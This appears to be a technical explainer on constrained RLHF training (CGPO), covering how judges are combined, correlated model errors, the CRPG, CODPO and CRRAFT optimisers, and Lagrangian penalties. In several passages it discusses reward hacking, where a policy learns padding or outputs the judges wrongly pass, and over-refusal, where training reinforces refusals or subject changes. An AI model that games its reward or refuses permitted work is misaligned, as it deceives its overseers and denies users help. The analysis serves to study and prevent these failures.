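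A developer could apply both the safety judge and the false refusal judge to such prompts. The two constraints are compatible in principle, because refusing a truly dangerous request isn't a false refusal. But CGPO's false refusal judge doesn't receive the prompt, so it fails justified refusals too. If a user asked for bomb instructions, the safety judge would fail a reply that supplied them, and the false refusal judge would fail a refusal. A reply that changed the subject might pass both, so the policy could learn to do that instead of refusing.

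If even one training prompt has no acceptable response, CGPO's optimisation problem has no solution, because it requires the policy's responses to satisfy every constraint with probability 1 across the training prompts. Training would still run, but the convergence guarantee that Xu and colleagues give for one of their optimisers would no longer apply, because it assumes that the best policy always satisfies the constraints.

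A good answer to the question about cleaners can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after breathing the fumes, without giving quantities or a method. For this pair of constraints, adding the prompt to the false refusal judge's template is a better first step than inventing a new combination rule.

Under the one-failure rule, every judge already has a veto, including the safety judge. Safety can take priority only if another judge loses its veto in certain cases. With a safety judge and one other judge, for example, the rule could accept responses that pass both and, if there are none, accept those that pass the safety judge.

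Suppose the policy produces four responses to the question about cleaners: a recipe with quantities, two refusals and the careful answer. The careful answer is the only positive example under either rule. If the policy had produced a third refusal instead of the careful answer, the one-failure rule would give no positive examples, while the priority rule would give three, all refusals. Training on those refusals would make the careful answer rarer in the next batch, so the fallback would apply more often and reinforce refusals further.

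The fallback makes sense for requests that the policy should refuse. But once someone has identified those requests, they can go into the harmful-intent task, and CGPO can handle them without ranking its judges.

### Several judges for one constraint

A developer who distrusts a single safety judge might add two more. Suppose each of the three misjudges 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

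| Rule | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 10% |
| All three must pass the response | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two must pass it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| At least one must pass it | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Suppose three judges each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another. If all three must approve a response, the filter rejects a good response when any judge is wrong, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. It accepts a bad response only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$. A majority vote is wrong when at least two judges are wrong, so its error rate is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$.

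Putting the three judges directly into AllTrueJudge would produce the second row, because it can't detect that they all check the same thing. To use a majority vote, the developer can write a custom judge that polls the three and returns one verdict, then put that judge into AllTrueJudge alongside the judges for other constraints. A majority vote across different constraints would be a mistake, because with seven constraints it would pass a dangerous response that met the other six.

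The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei write in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that adding independent reviewers makes the group more accurate if each reviewer is right at least half the time, and that an optimal weighting of the reviewers exists when their accuracies are known.

For judges that are equally reliable on good and bad responses, the standard weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy. A judge with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 2.94, and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. If a panel has one 95% judge and two 70% judges, the 95% judge outweighs the other two combined, so its verdict should always stand. Equal votes would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 89%, below the 95% of the best judge alone.

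Many judges make one kind of error much more often than the other. Suppose two mathematics checkers err independently, and each rejects 14% of correct answers but accepts 1% of wrong ones. Accepting an answer if either checker passes it reduces false rejections to 2% and raises false acceptances to 2%. Requiring both to pass it would raise false rejections to 26%. Huang and colleagues applied the first rule by having a language model re-examine only the answers that a program had rejected.

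A single unit test usually passes many broken programs but rarely fails a working one, so it makes sense to require a program to pass every test.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The majority-voting figures depend heavily on the judges making errors independently. If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, every rule gives the same result as a single judge, with a 10% error rate in each direction. In the middle row below, the judges give identical verdicts on half of the responses and err independently on the other half.

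| How the judges err | All must pass: good rejected | All must pass: bad accepted | Majority vote: either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Half shared | 19% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Agreement among all three judges protects strongly against bad responses only in the first row. When half of the errors are shared, bad responses get through about 50 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Under majority voting, even a very large panel would still have an error rate of about 5%, because on half of the responses it is effectively one judge.

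There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

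More accurate models also had more correlated errors. This is a problem for developers, who would naturally build a panel from the three best models available.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model to trust. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak members alone are unlikely to explain the vote's lower accuracy, because 15 independent voters who were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions would reach about 95% by majority.

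Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so their agreement figures don't carry over directly to pass-or-fail judges, which always give the same verdict when they are both wrong. The developer needs to know how often two judges are wrong on the same response, and can find this from the labelled sample used to measure each judge's errors. Two judges with independent 10% error rates would both be wrong on about 1% of responses. If both are wrong on 5.5%, they match the half-shared row of the table.

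Developers were combining reward models before CGPO, and shared errors are a concern there too. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes in its subtitle that ensembles, or groups, of reward models "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". This is the result to expect if the models in an ensemble share some errors but not all.

Scores are also harder to combine than verdicts. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so one reward model's scores may all be higher than another's. A cautious developer might take the lowest score any reward model gives, which is the nearest equivalent of requiring every judge to pass the response. The reward model with the lowest typical scores would then determine the result in most cases.

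According to Hugging Face, the same paper proposed adding a term to reward-model training, $\eta\,(r(s,a_p) + r(s,a_n))^2$, that pulls scores towards an average of zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, a pair of responses scored 1 and −1 adds no penalty, while a pair scored 11 and 9 adds 4, though the gap is 2 in both cases. Pass-or-fail verdicts don't need this term.

Choosing judges that work differently is probably the best way to make a panel's errors less alike. A program that compares final answers and a language model that reads the whole solution have less in common than two language models from the same family. The developer should still measure the overlap, because the Google and Writer models matched closely even though they seemed unrelated.

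### Vote on each constraint before combining

When several judges each check several constraints, the order of the steps matters. Suppose three language models check a response for factual accuracy and for safety:

| Judge | Factual accuracy | Safety | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the developer takes a vote on each constraint and then combines the results, the response passes both constraints. But it fails by two to one if the developer instead takes a vote on the models' overall verdicts.

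*Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (Miyashita, 2017) compares these two procedures for group decisions in general. It finds that when a "yes" requires every premise to be true, voting on the premises is more likely to avoid a wrong "no", which for a mixture of judges is a false rejection.

If most judges pass a response overall, most must also have passed it on each constraint, so voting on each constraint separately accepts every response that voting on overall verdicts accepts, and sometimes more. With three judges, two constraints and independent 10% errors, voting by constraint wrongly rejects 5.5% of good responses, compared with 9.5% for voting on overall verdicts. Voting by constraint also accepts slightly more responses that violate one constraint, 2.7% compared with 2.3%. With seven constraints, the false rejection rates are 18% for voting by constraint and 53% for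 voting on overall verdicts. Asking each judge model for a single overall verdict would require fewer calls but could reject a large share of the policy's good responses.

### Partial credit

Another option is to score a response by the share of checks it passes. This is a natural fit for rubrics, which are lists of requirements written for a particular prompt. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training project from Meta, generates rubrics for complex instructions, trains a model to verify responses against them, and uses that model's feedback in reinforcement learning. The paper reports a significant improvement in instruction following. With any rubric, the developer can reward only responses that meet every requirement or give credit for each requirement met.

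As with SEIF's reward, partial credit reduces the effect of a judge's mistakes. If seven judges each independently reject 20% of good responses by mistake, a perfect response gets an average score of 0.8. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same response passes 21% of the time.

Partial credit also gives a weak policy more to learn from. Suppose each response has a 60% chance of meeting each of seven requirements, independently. Only 2.8% of responses would meet all seven, and with four responses per prompt, about 89% of prompts would have no response that met them all. Partial credit could still separate a response that met five requirements from one that met two.

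The weakness, as with the weighted sums in Yuan and colleagues' runs, is that meeting one requirement can make up for missing another. A response that meets six of seven requirements scores 0.86, even if the one it misses is safety. Missing one usually matters less when the requirements are word limits and style rules.

A developer can combine the two approaches by making essential constraints compulsory and giving partial credit for the rest. If $H$ contains the essential constraints and $S$ the $m$ others, the score is

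$$\prod_{h \in H} J_h(s,a) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S} J_k(s,a)$$

A response that fails the safety check scores 0 however well it is formatted, while a safe response that meets three of four style rules scores 0.75. Someone still has to decide which requirements are essential. Each essential requirement also adds to the chance of rejecting a good response, which is a reason to keep their number small.

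### Sending disagreements to a better judge

A developer can use disagreement between judges to choose which responses to check more closely. If three judges each err independently on 10% of responses, they will split on 27% of them. The developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and refer the split ones to a stronger model or a person.

If the referee is wrong on 5% of the referred cases, the overall error rate falls to about 1.5%, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. But these cases divided the original judges, so they may be hard for the referee too. A majority of the original judges is wrong on 10% of them, and referral helps only if the referee is wrong less often than that. A CGPO run also handles more than 600,000 items, so referring 27% of them would mean over 160,000 cases, far too many for people to read.

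Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested a related idea with a group of reward models. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. The researchers measure disagreement with *vote entropy*:

$$VE(s) = -\sum_j \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j$$

Here $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. If five reward models all choose the same response, the entropy is 0. A three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different choices give 1.61.

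AERO divides each batch into prompts with high and low disagreement, choosing the dividing line that best separates the two groups. It sends the high-disagreement prompts to an oracle, a trusted source of preferences, and uses the reward models' own labels for the rest. The policy learns from both sets of labels, but the reward models learn only from the oracle's, because training them on their own labels could gradually reinforce their mistakes.

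In tests with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, AERO generally achieved higher win rates than three other methods for the same number of oracle queries. Its lead over SEA, the strongest of the three on the Llama model, was smaller but consistent. The oracle was a reward model that was also used to compute the win rates, so they partly measure how well each policy learned to score well on that model. The researchers also tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an outside judge, and describe those results as competitive.

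AERO's voters choose the best response, while a mixture of judges checks whether each response meets a constraint. AERO's results therefore support the idea of referral, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would help CGPO.

Singhal and colleagues distinguish disagreement between confident reward models from cases where all the models are uncertain. They drop pairs of responses when the average uncertainty is too high, with a cutoff equivalent to a preference probability between 29% and 71%. CGPO's language-model judges also produce probabilities, so a developer could make the same distinction. Pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 suggest that one judge has missed something a referee could find. Three probabilities near 0.5 suggest that the constraint itself is vague and needs rewording.

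Referral can't find mistakes that all the judges share. If three judges make identical errors, they never disagree, so no response goes to the referee and the full 10% error rate remains. AERO has the same limitation because it accepts the reward models' labels wherever they agree. A developer should therefore also refer a small random sample of unanimous verdicts.

People are most useful for borderline requests, where the judges disagree about what the policy should do. If a person decides that the question about cleaners deserves a careful answer, that decision applies to every response to the prompt, including those in later rounds of training. This takes far less work than reviewing each response.

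## Turning verdicts into a policy update

Once the judges have sorted a batch of responses into passes and failures, the training code has to convert those verdicts and the reward model's scores into changes to the policy's parameters. The problem CGPO sets out to solve is

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_w}\big[r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_w}\big((s,a) \in F\big) = 1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

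The first condition allows no violations on any training prompt, and the second caps the KL divergence.

A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so training can approach the first condition but never meet it. Many methods for constrained training add a penalty for violations and keep adjusting its weight. Xu and colleagues' three optimisers instead use the verdict on each response to determine how it enters the update, with no adjustable weight.

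The arithmetic problem with the answer −15 can illustrate all three. Suppose the policy writes these four responses:

| Response | Verdict | Raw score | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neat solution ending in 15 | Fail | 4.75 | 0.679 |
| B: solution ending in −15 | Pass | 4.59 | 0.643 |
| C: clumsy solution ending in −15 | Pass | 3.0 | 0.269 |
| D: stops without an answer | Fail | 2.0 | 0.119 |

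The scores for A and B come from the CGPO paper, and the other two are invented. The last column also uses an invented baseline score of 4.0.

### Scoring against a baseline response

Raw scores may not be comparable across prompts, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, gives a similar warning about datasets. CGPO therefore gives each prompt $s$ a fixed baseline response $\bar a$ and computes a *calibrated reward*:

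$$R_{\text{calib}}(s,a) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,\bar a)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $a$ to the baseline. Response B scores 0.59 higher than the baseline, so its calibrated reward is $\sigma(0.59) = 0.643$.

The baseline can come from existing data, such as an example response used for supervised fine-tuning or the preferred response in a human comparison. The reference policy can also generate one for each prompt before reinforcement learning starts.

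Calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one response with an extremely high raw score can't dominate the update. But this compression also weakens the signal once the policy's responses score far above the baseline. Responses that score 4 and 5 points above it get nearly equal rewards, 0.982 and 0.993, even though the one-point gap means people would choose the second 73% of the time. Comparisons between prompts also depend on the baselines being of similar quality, because beating an expert's answer 64% of the time is harder than beating a weak draft that often.

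Calibration doesn't correct the reward model's ranking. The wrong answer A still gets a higher reward than the right answer B, and only the judge's verdict can change that.

### CRPG: failures earn nothing

Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) keeps the calibrated reward of a passing response and sets that of a failing response to zero:

$$R_{\text{cr}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{calib}}(s,a) & \text{if } (s,a) \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

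Giving a failed reply a reward of zero penalizes it only because calibrated rewards are always positive. Raw scores can be negative, as in the paper's safety example, where the cautious reply scored −0.44. If the cautious reply passed and kept that score, a dangerous reply that failed and got zero would receive a higher reward.

In its simplest form, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\text{cr}}(s_i,a_i)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$$

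Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of response $a_i$ fastest. A response that fails has a reward of zero and drops out of the sum, so this version is strictly a filter.

The version that Xu and colleagues implemented subtracts the batch's mean reward from each response's reward to get that response's *advantage*. A negative advantage makes the response less likely. The table treats the four responses as the whole batch and leaves out a factor for KL divergence, explained below.

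| Response | Advantage without judges | Advantage with judges |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, 4.75 | +0.252 | −0.228 |
| B: right, 4.59 | +0.216 | +0.415 |
| C: right, 3.0 | −0.159 | +0.041 |
| D: no answer, 2.0 | −0.308 | −0.228 |

Without judges, the update encourages the wrong answer A most strongly of the four responses and discourages the correct solution C. With the judge's verdicts, it encourages C and discourages A. It also now discourages both failed responses equally, although A only dropped a minus sign and D never reached an answer.

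CRPG as implemented therefore does more than filter, because its updates directly lower the probability of failed responses. Averaged over many batches, the policy moves in the same direction with or without subtracting the mean. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so reinforcing the passes already takes probability from the failures. Subtracting the mean makes the update depend less on which responses the policy samples.

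A response that passes the judge isn't always reinforced, because its advantage is positive only if its reward exceeds the batch mean. In this batch, response C would get a negative advantage if its raw score were below about 2.70. Its advantage would also be negative, at −0.013, if the baseline score were 6.0 instead of 4.0.

In a real run, the mean covers all the prompts in a task's batch. If that mean were 0.4, response C would get −0.131 and response A −0.4. CRPG would penalize the correct solution less than the wrong one, but it would still make both less likely. This may be acceptable in general chat, where good responses are plentiful, but it is less acceptable in difficult mathematics, where the policy may rarely produce a correct solution.

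A developer could fix this by adding a reward for passing itself. If CRPG added 1 to the reward of every pass, the advantages in the example would be −0.728, +0.915, +0.541 and −0.728, and response C's advantage would be safely positive. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward with this structure. A program checks the response and assigns a reward, and if that reward is positive, the response earns a bonus when a language model also rates its quality above a threshold. The paper uses this design as a baseline for its own method, which did better on most measures, so the results don't show that the design is the best one.

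**The KL factor.** CRPG also reduces the reward for responses that have drifted from the reference policy. For a single response, the drift is

$$d(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi_w(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

and CRPG multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on it:

$$\tilde R_{\text{cr}}(s,a) = \max\left\{1 - \frac{d(s,a)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right\} \cdot R_{\text{cr}}(s,a)$$

With a limit of 10, for example, a response that has become about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy has a drift of 5, so it keeps half its reward. At a drift of 10 or more, it gets no reward, and CRPG treats it like a failure. A response that has become less likely has a negative drift, so its factor is above 1 and it gets a bonus.

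The drift covers the whole response, so small changes to each token add up. If each token in a 200-token response has become 5% more likely, the drift is 9.8. The same limit is therefore much tighter for long responses than for short ones, which matters for mathematics and code, where solutions can be long.

Multiplying the reward by a factor is safer here than subtracting a KL penalty from it, because a failed response gets a reward of zero whatever the factor is. With a subtracted penalty of $0.1 \times d$, a failed response that had become less likely, with a drift of $d = -5$, would get a reward of +0.5.

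The formula supports a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' statement that the factor "strictly bounds the overall KL divergence". A response beyond the limit loses its reward, and if the mean is positive, subtracting it then pushes the policy back. But a single large update can still carry the policy past the limit, and the correction comes only when the policy produces another response beyond the limit.

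### CODPO: one pass against one failure

Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization (CODPO) adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO normally uses pairs collected in advance. CODPO builds new ones from the policy's current responses, taking the highest-scoring pass $a^+$ as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring failure $a^-$ as the rejected one. Training then increases

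$$\ell = \log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(s,a^+) - \beta\, d(s,a^-)\big)$$

This quantity rises as the passing response becomes more likely compared with the failing one, relative to the reference policy. Both responses answer the same prompt, so CODPO can choose the pair using raw scores instead of the calibrated reward.

Each gradient has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the quantity inside the brackets, and this weight shrinks as the policy learns the preference. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy still matches the reference policy, the weight is 0.05. Once the passing response has become ten times as likely and the failing response a tenth as likely, the weight is about 0.039.

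DPO can also succeed on its own terms while making good responses rarer. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.1%. The gap has moved the right way, so $\ell$ has improved, but the policy now produces the preferred response half as often. To prevent this, CODPO adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response, divided by its length $|a^+|$ and scaled by a setting $\lambda$:

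$$\tilde\ell = \ell + \frac{\lambda}{|a^+|}\log \pi_w(a^+ \mid s)$$

The paper's printed update has a sign error. It subtracts the gradient of $\tilde\ell$ but should add it, because the paper defines $\ell$ as a quantity to increase. Subtracting the gradient would train the policy to prefer the failure.

In the example, CODPO pairs response B with response D. Response A, the wrong answer with the highest score, isn't in the pair, so the update never directly lowers its probability. This follows from the selection formula, though Xu and colleagues don't discuss it. Training on B might even make A more likely by reinforcing the text they share, since both cancel the same factors in similar words.

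CODPO builds its pair using the failed response that the reward model scores lowest, but the most damaging failures are the ones with high scores. The pair therefore trains the policy on a ranking the reward model already gets right, which is a serious gap in a method meant to prevent reward hacking.

Pairing the best pass with the highest-scoring failure would address this. Here it would set B against A, two similar solutions that differ mainly in the sign. But it would also make the judge's false rejections more harmful. If the judge failed a good response because of its formatting, that response would probably be the highest-scoring failure, and the policy would learn to avoid it. The original rule is less sensitive to such mistakes, so the alternative makes more sense with a precise judge. CODPO did worse than the other two optimisers on most of the paper's benchmarks, but the paper doesn't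 test whether the pairing rule was the reason.

### CRRAFT: imitating the best survivor

Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) builds on RAFT, in which the policy repeatedly imitates its own highest-scoring response. CRRAFT first discards every response that fails a judge or whose drift exceeds the limit. From the rest, it takes the response $a^*$ with the highest raw score and makes it more likely, with its calibrated reward as the weight:

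$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{calib}}(s_i,a_i^*)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i^* \mid s_i)$$

In the example, CRRAFT imitates response B with a weight of 0.643. Without the judge, it would imitate the wrong answer A with a weight of 0.679.

The calibrated reward determines how much a prompt's winning response counts compared with winners on other prompts, but it doesn't affect which response wins. Plain RAFT counts all winners equally. If response B were missing, CRRAFT would train on the clumsy solution C with a weight of only 0.269.

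Of the three optimisers as implemented, only CRRAFT is strictly a filter, because a discarded response has no direct effect on the update. The judge's false rejections therefore do less harm under CRRAFT. If the judge wrongly failed response B, CRRAFT would lose a good example and train the model to imitate C instead, whereas CRPG would give B an advantage of −0.067 and make a correct solution less likely.

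However, CRRAFT learns nothing from the three responses it doesn't imitate. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with a method closer to CRPG, using Llama models trained to alternate between solving a mathematics problem and checking the solution. The second method uses every response, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It gave stronger results than RAFT when the researchers also rewarded each solution and check, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using the failures.

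### Prompts where every response gets the same verdict

A judge helps most when some responses to a prompt pass and others fail, but often they all get the same verdict. With four responses per prompt, each passing independently 95% of the time, all four pass on 81% of prompts. At a 30% pass rate, all four fail on 24% of prompts.

| Optimiser | All four pass | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG | The reward model alone ranks them | All get the same push, downwards if the batch mean is positive |
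| CODPO | The lowest-scoring pass becomes the rejected response | The prompt can be skipped |
| CRRAFT | The policy imitates the highest-scoring response within the drift limit | The policy can imitate the baseline response if it passes the judges; otherwise, the prompt can be skipped |

When all four pass, the judges have no influence, and CGPO becomes ordinary training against a reward model for that prompt. This is useful if the reward model scores passing responses well, since the policy can learn to write clearer solutions once it gets the answers right. But if the reward model gives higher scores to padding or a confident tone, the judges don't stop the policy from learning them. As the policy improves, all four pass on a larger share of prompts.

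*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a similar situation in training a judge to choose between two responses. In 78% of groups, all the samples chose the same response, so rewarding only correct choices would have taught the judge nothing from those groups. The developers added a graded reward for how closely the judge's scores matched the target scores, which still varied between samples. They subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would have magnified small differences in the graded reward.

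CRPG also doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch consists of four responses that all pass, with calibrated rewards of 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67. Their advantages run from −0.015 to +0.015, so the update barely changes anything. Dividing by the standard deviation would stretch this range to −1.34 to +1.34, and would give response B in the original example an advantage of 1.57. A trivial preference between correct answers would then count almost as much as the difference between right and wrong.

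When all four responses to a prompt fail, CRPG has no passing response to reinforce. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.4, each failure gets an advantage of −0.4, and the KL factor can't soften this penalty because the failures' rewards are already zero. If the policy never produces a pass on that prompt, these penalties cancel out on average, so they add noise without teaching the policy what to do instead.

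CRRAFT is the only one of the three optimisers that can supply a correct example in this case. A baseline response has a calibrated reward of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the formula gives it more weight than the policy's own clumsy solution C. But the baseline helps only if it passes the judges. A good answer from existing data may well pass, while one from the reference policy will often fail on the same hard problems. A developer using CRRAFT on hard mathematics therefore has good reason to take the baselines from existing data.

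### Adding up the tasks

CGPO's Algorithm 2 extends the method to several tasks. At each step, it computes a separate update direction $\tilde g_l$ for every task $l$, using that task's prompts, judges, reward model, batch size and optimiser. It then adds them together with fixed task weights $\rho_l$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \sum_{l=1}^{L} \rho_l\, \tilde g_l(\pi_{w_t})$$

All the directions start from the same parameters $w_t$, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter.

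The tasks still share one set of parameters, so their updates can conflict. Suppose the general chat task would raise a parameter by 0.6 and the harmful intent task, which covers safety, would lower it by 0.4. With equal weights of 0.5, the parameter rises by 0.1 before scaling by the step size, the opposite direction from the safety update. Such conflicts may be mild in a large model, but Algorithm 2 has no step that detects or resolves them.

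Task weights also don't fully determine how much each task counts. If CODPO skips half of a task's prompts and the average still includes them as zeros, the task's contribution to the update shrinks by about half. Mixing optimisers creates a further imbalance, since CRRAFT's weight in the example is 0.643, while CODPO's starts at 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$, ignoring its extra likelihood term. Each CGPO run in the paper's comparison avoided the imbalance from mixing by using one optimiser, with settings adapted to each task.

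*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) later applied this approach, training with CRRAFT for about 10,000 steps and choosing the best of four responses each time. The objectives were helpfulness, safety and "love", a score based on users' reactions. Love tended to rise with helpfulness and fall as safety rose. The developers made each objective a separate task with its own prompts and found that simple mixing worked reasonably well, provided the prompts resembled those used to train the reward model. This is their own assessment, and it concerns the optimiser and the separation of tasks more than the judges.

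### What the convergence theorem covers

Xu and colleagues support CRPG with a theorem about its long-run behaviour. Let $\pi_c^*$ be the policy with the highest expected reward among those that always satisfy the constraints. After $t$ updates, according to Theorem 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c^*}[R_{\text{cr}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{w_t}}[R_{\text{cr}}] \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{poly}(t)}\right), \qquad P_{\pi_{w_t}}\big((s,a) \notin F\big) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{poly}(t)}\right)$$

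The first bound means that the policy's expected reward approaches the best possible value. The second means that its probability of violating a constraint approaches zero. Both apply only to the training prompts, so neither guarantees anything about new ones.

The theorem applies only if every training prompt has at least one acceptable response. It also requires "a few mild assumptions", which the paper doesn't list, and the appendices contain no proof. The assumptions matter because reaching the best possible policy is a strong claim for a network with 70 billion parameters, which learns from small samples and may never produce the best response to some prompts. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves similar bounds for a different method and names the assumption that keeps them finite. Readers can therefore check whether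 that assumption fits a given problem, which they can't do for Theorem 1. The 2025 paper also shows that slightly tightening the constraints can remove the remaining violations.

The bounds don't predict how long training would take either. The notation $O(1/\text{poly}(t))$ leaves both a constant and an exponent unspecified. If the constant is 1, then after the 600 updates of a CGPO run, a bound of $1/t^2$ would be about 0.000003, while a bound of $1/t^{0.1}$ would be about 0.53. Both fit the theorem, but the second would allow more than half of the policy's responses to violate a constraint.

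The theorem covers only CRPG's simplest update, without the subtracted mean or the KL factor. Subtracting the mean keeps the update's average direction, so a similar result might still hold with that change. The KL factor changes the rewards and could lead to a different policy. Xu and colleagues give no such theorem for CODPO or CRRAFT.

Finally, the theorem takes the constraint set $F$ as given. In training, the judged-feasible region replaces it, so even a perfect proof would show only that the policy learns to satisfy the judges. Suppose the mathematics judge mistakenly passed response A. CRRAFT would imitate the wrong answer with a weight of 0.679, and CODPO would train the policy to prefer it to response D. CRPG would give it an advantage of +0.281, more than the +0.252 it gets with no judge, because the judge still fails response D, which lowers the batch mean.

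## Filter, penalty or adjustable weight

CGPO's optimisers never let a high score make up for a failed check. A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that breaks a constraint, which a high enough score could still outweigh. In the arithmetic example, the wrong answer A scores 4.75, and the correct solutions B and C score 4.59 and 3.0. A penalty of 1 lowers A to 3.75, which is below B but still above the clumsy C. Only a penalty above 1.75 puts A below both. A developer who fixes the penalty in advance therefore has to guess how large the reward model's errors can be. A huge penalty avoids the guess but behaves much like a filter, because no score can outweigh it.

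### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* changes the size of the penalty during training. The developer gives each response a cost $c(s,a)$ and sets a limit $d$ on the average:

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(s,a)] \le d$$

If a response costs 1 when it fails the judge and 0 when it passes, the average cost is the violation rate, and $d = 0.02$ allows at most 2% violations. The method attaches a weight $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, to any excess over the limit:

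$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_w \; \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(s,a)] - d\big)$$

The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, so $\lambda$ is the current penalty for a failure. After each batch, the training code measures the violation rate $\hat v$ and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat v - d)\}$$

The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it. Suppose $\eta = 2$ and 12% of responses fail. Each update adds 0.2, so A falls below B after one update and below C after nine. If violations then stop, the multiplier falls by 0.04 per update and takes 45 updates to return from 1.8 to zero. During that time, the policy's incentive to be cautious is stronger than necessary.

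Small batches also give noisy estimates. With a true violation rate of 2%, about 13% of batches of 100 responses contain no failures at all. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) smooths the estimate with a moving average. It also updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is the excess of the average cost over its limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J_C = 0.5$, a multiplier of 4 grows by 22% in one update, but a multiplier of 0.01 grows by only 0.05%. If the policy violates a constraint after meeting it for a long time, the multiplier could therefore be slow to grow back.

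Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to helpfulness and harm in *Safe RLHF*. They collected separate human labels for each, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a *cost model* on the harm labels, with costs above zero for harmful responses. Their first formulation, like CGPO's, requires every response to have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee in reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

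Over three rounds of training that began with the model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that human labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also improved in human comparisons. The researchers added new attack prompts from the second round onwards, so the gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. Their comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates its effect better. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and the researchers tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

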